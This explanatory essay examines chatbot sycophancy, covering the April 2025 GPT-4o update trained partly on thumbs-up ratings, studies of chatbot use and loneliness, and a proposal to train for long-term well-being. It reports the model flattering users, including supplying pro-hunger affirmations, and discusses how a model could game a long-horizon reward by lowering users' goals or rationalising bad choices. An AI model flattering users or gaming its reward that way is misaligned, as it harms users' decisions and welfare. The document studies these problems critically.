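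## Chatbots trained on users' immediate approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released a real counterpart to the hypothetical power-grid agent, a model that had learned to score well on a flawed objective. It was an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have, which researchers call sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and the chatbot supplied them.

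### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days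 earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A small example shows how an extra signal can tip the balance. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 0.6 points ahead. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, then

advantage of flattery = 0.6w − 0.4(1 − w) = w − 0.4.

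With a weight of 30% on ratings, training makes flattery rarer. With a weight of 50%, training makes it more common.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally had good results. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the new model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' immediate approval.

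The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B test results look good.

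OpenAI noticed the fault within days because flattery is easy to see in a conversation. If an update left people slightly lonelier six months later, few of them would connect their loneliness to the update.

### Why training reinforces the pleasing reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, which looks likely to fail. The chatbot can praise the idea or point out the risks. Suppose also that 80% of users give the flattering reply a thumbs-up, compared with 50% for the candid one. A thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1.

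| Reply | Average rating | Welfare today | Welfare over the next year | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | +0.6 | +1 | −5 | −4 |
| Candid | 0 | −1 | +3 | +2 |

Training on the ratings makes the flattering reply more likely. If the chatbot starts out flattering 20% of the time and each round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.35, it flatters 53% of the time after five rounds and 83% after ten. Over the ten rounds, the average rating rises from 0.12 to 0.50, while average welfare falls from +0.8 to −3.0.

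Training on total welfare would have the opposite effect, but it runs into the credit assignment problem of working out which earlier action caused a later result. By the time the restaurant fails, the user has had hundreds of other conversations with the chatbot, talked to her family, and may have changed jobs or fallen ill. A single number for her welfare that year does not show which reply, if any, made the difference.

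Detecting a small long-term effect on welfare requires averaging over a great many users. Suppose that a more candid chatbot raises life satisfaction a year later by 0.02 points on a ten-point scale, and that the standard deviation between people is 2 points. A trial would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By contrast, about 40 ratings of each reply would be enough to detect the gap between 80% and 50% approval. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the larger trial, but it would take a year and test only one habit of the model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about that time.

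Experiments confirm that people initially prefer a model that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o. Of these, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering version. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

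A chatbot's initial appeal can also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model to be either warm and eager for friendship or cold and formal. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who trained on first-session ratings would therefore have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the warmth.

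Users can give high ratings to conversations that harm them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In rare cases, the chatbot undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated the conversations positively.

### How often newer models flatter

Developers can reduce flattery by adding a signal that does not depend on pleasing the user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%), and when users pushed back against what Claude had told them (18%).

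Anthropic then created artificial relationship problems that imitated the ways people push back. Claude answered each one twice, and another copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles. Anthropic tested its new models by having them continue real conversations in which an older model had flattered the user. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered about half as often as Opus 4.6.

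Many other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the whole improvement. The graders were also versions of Claude and may share some of its blind spots. The figures date from spring 2026, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

### What a few weeks of chatbot use does to people

A company can halve the rate of flattery without knowing whether anyone is better off. For that, researchers have to follow the users.

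In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels.

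But people decided for themselves how long to talk, so the extra time may be a result of loneliness rather than its cause. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Without a group that used no chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not separate these changes from the effects of holidays or the season. The random assignment does support comparisons between conditions. For example, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics.

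Kirk and colleagues randomised the model's personality, which allows firmer conclusions about its effects. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future, but made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and this was somewhat more common with the warm versions.

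Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional well-being was no different. Their satisfaction was probably lower because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The difference is small and might be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose dilemmas in which agreeing with the user was likely to be unwise.

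Improvements in people's lives from good advice are also hard to detect. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their well-being had improved no more than that of people who had chatted about their hobbies.

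In a five-day trial with 992 people, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that knew personal details about the user with one that did not. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they thought it was came mostly from talking to it repeatedly, so a single-session test would miss them.

Trials of this length can rule out large average effects within a month. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the plausible difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions ranged from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which includes a possible loss of 0.03. Four weeks of data are not enough to tell whether such a loss would fade after the first month or recur every month and add up to 0.36 after a year.

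Trials also miss rare harms. If a chatbot pushed one user in 10,000 into a mental health crisis, a trial of 1,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including even one case. The same rate among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would mean 50,000 cases.

Longer studies exist, but they are usually observational. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up intensive use reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. But Zhang and colleagues measured that time, later chatbot use and later well-being in the same survey. Someone who lost a friend during the year might have become unhappier and turned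 to the chatbot as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

### Training for well-being

Despite these results, AI may be able to improve well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a tool built for that purpose. University students became less lonely over the semester whether or not they had the tool, but loneliness fell slightly faster among those who did.

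In August 2026, a group of computer scientists, a psychologist and a philosopher argued in *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) that every provider of language models should offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users who opted in could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The model would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Ordinary training on preferences would remain the default for tasks such as coding and summarising.

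The proposal includes three ways to get a training signal, in order of cost:

- **Score single replies.** Graders look for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a user see another person's point of view, or offering sympathy without endorsing her version of events. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better lives.
- **Predict the outcome.** A second model, called a value model, estimates during a conversation how things will turn out for the user, and each reply earns the change in that estimate.
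- **Compare whole conversations.** Users report later whether they regret what they did, and training favours the kinds of conversation that led to less regret. This avoids judging single replies, but the reports take weeks or months to collect.

The value model is a direct attempt to solve credit assignment. Suppose it predicts at the start that the user will eventually rate the outcome 5 out of 10. The prediction rises to 6 after the first reply and falls to 3 after the second. After the third and last reply, the user's later rating of 4 replaces the prediction. The three replies therefore score +1, −3 and +1. These scores always add up to the final rating minus the opening prediction, here −1, so the chatbot gains nothing overall by raising the predictions in the middle. If the value model is accurate, the scores identify the second reply as the harmful one. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge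 that this method does not help anyone decide what the final rating should measure.

### Whether a longer horizon creates a new proxy

A rating given six months later is still a proxy for welfare, though probably a better one than an immediate thumbs-up, because the user has seen how the advice turned out. But a model trained to raise that rating could do so without helping. It could steer people away from ambitious choices they might regret, or persuade them afterwards that a bad choice was fine. A model rewarded for users' progress towards their goals could increase its reward by suggesting easier goals.

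Missing survey answers can also reverse a comparison between two versions of a chatbot. Suppose the first improves every user's welfare by 1. The second improves it by 3 for 60% of users and lowers it by 4 for the rest, who stop using the service and ignore the survey. The second version scores 3 among those who reply, although its average across all users is 0.2.

The choice of long-term measure matters. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. If a company measured that by whether people kept coming back, it would reward the attachment that Kirk and colleagues observed in people who were enjoying the chatbot less. A chatbot can also change what its users want, much as a credit model can cause some of the defaults it predicts. A measure of the user's welfare also leaves out everyone else. A chatbot that always takes a woman's side in arguments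 with her husband might satisfy her for years at his expense, which is why Anderson and colleagues want separate limits on harm to other people.

They suggest using the follow-up surveys only for evaluation at first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. This seems wise, and a company could go further by permanently keeping some measures out of training. If the measure used in training improved while the others got worse, the company would have a warning that the model was exploiting the training measure. OpenAI had no such independent measure of flattery in April 2025.

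### The objection of paternalism

Training for well-being requires someone to decide what well-being is. A user who wants comfort after a break-up may not want a company to decide that criticism would do her more good. Philosophers disagree about what well-being is, so any choice the company makes will conflict with some users' views. Measuring well-being months after a conversation could also mean collecting intimate information about people's lives.

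Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, know its purpose and be free to leave it. This resembles hiring a personal trainer, and people don't usually call a trainer paternalistic for insisting on another lap. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Training on thumbs-up ratings also steers users, who never chose it.

A harder problem is that the opt-in design may not reach the people who need it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their choice experiment that offering a selection of styles is unlikely to be enough, since most people picked the flattering chatbot. But participants chose after short conversations with unlabelled chatbots, and some might have chosen differently if they had known what each was designed to do. Making the well-being mode the default would reach more people, but it would also apply the company's idea of well-being to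 users who never asked for it.

Anderson and colleagues also want the well-being mode to watch for warning signs over time, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing distress. The chatbot could then slow down, mention the pattern and ask whether the user would like a different role. The user would still decide, but the chatbot would have to monitor their state of mind.
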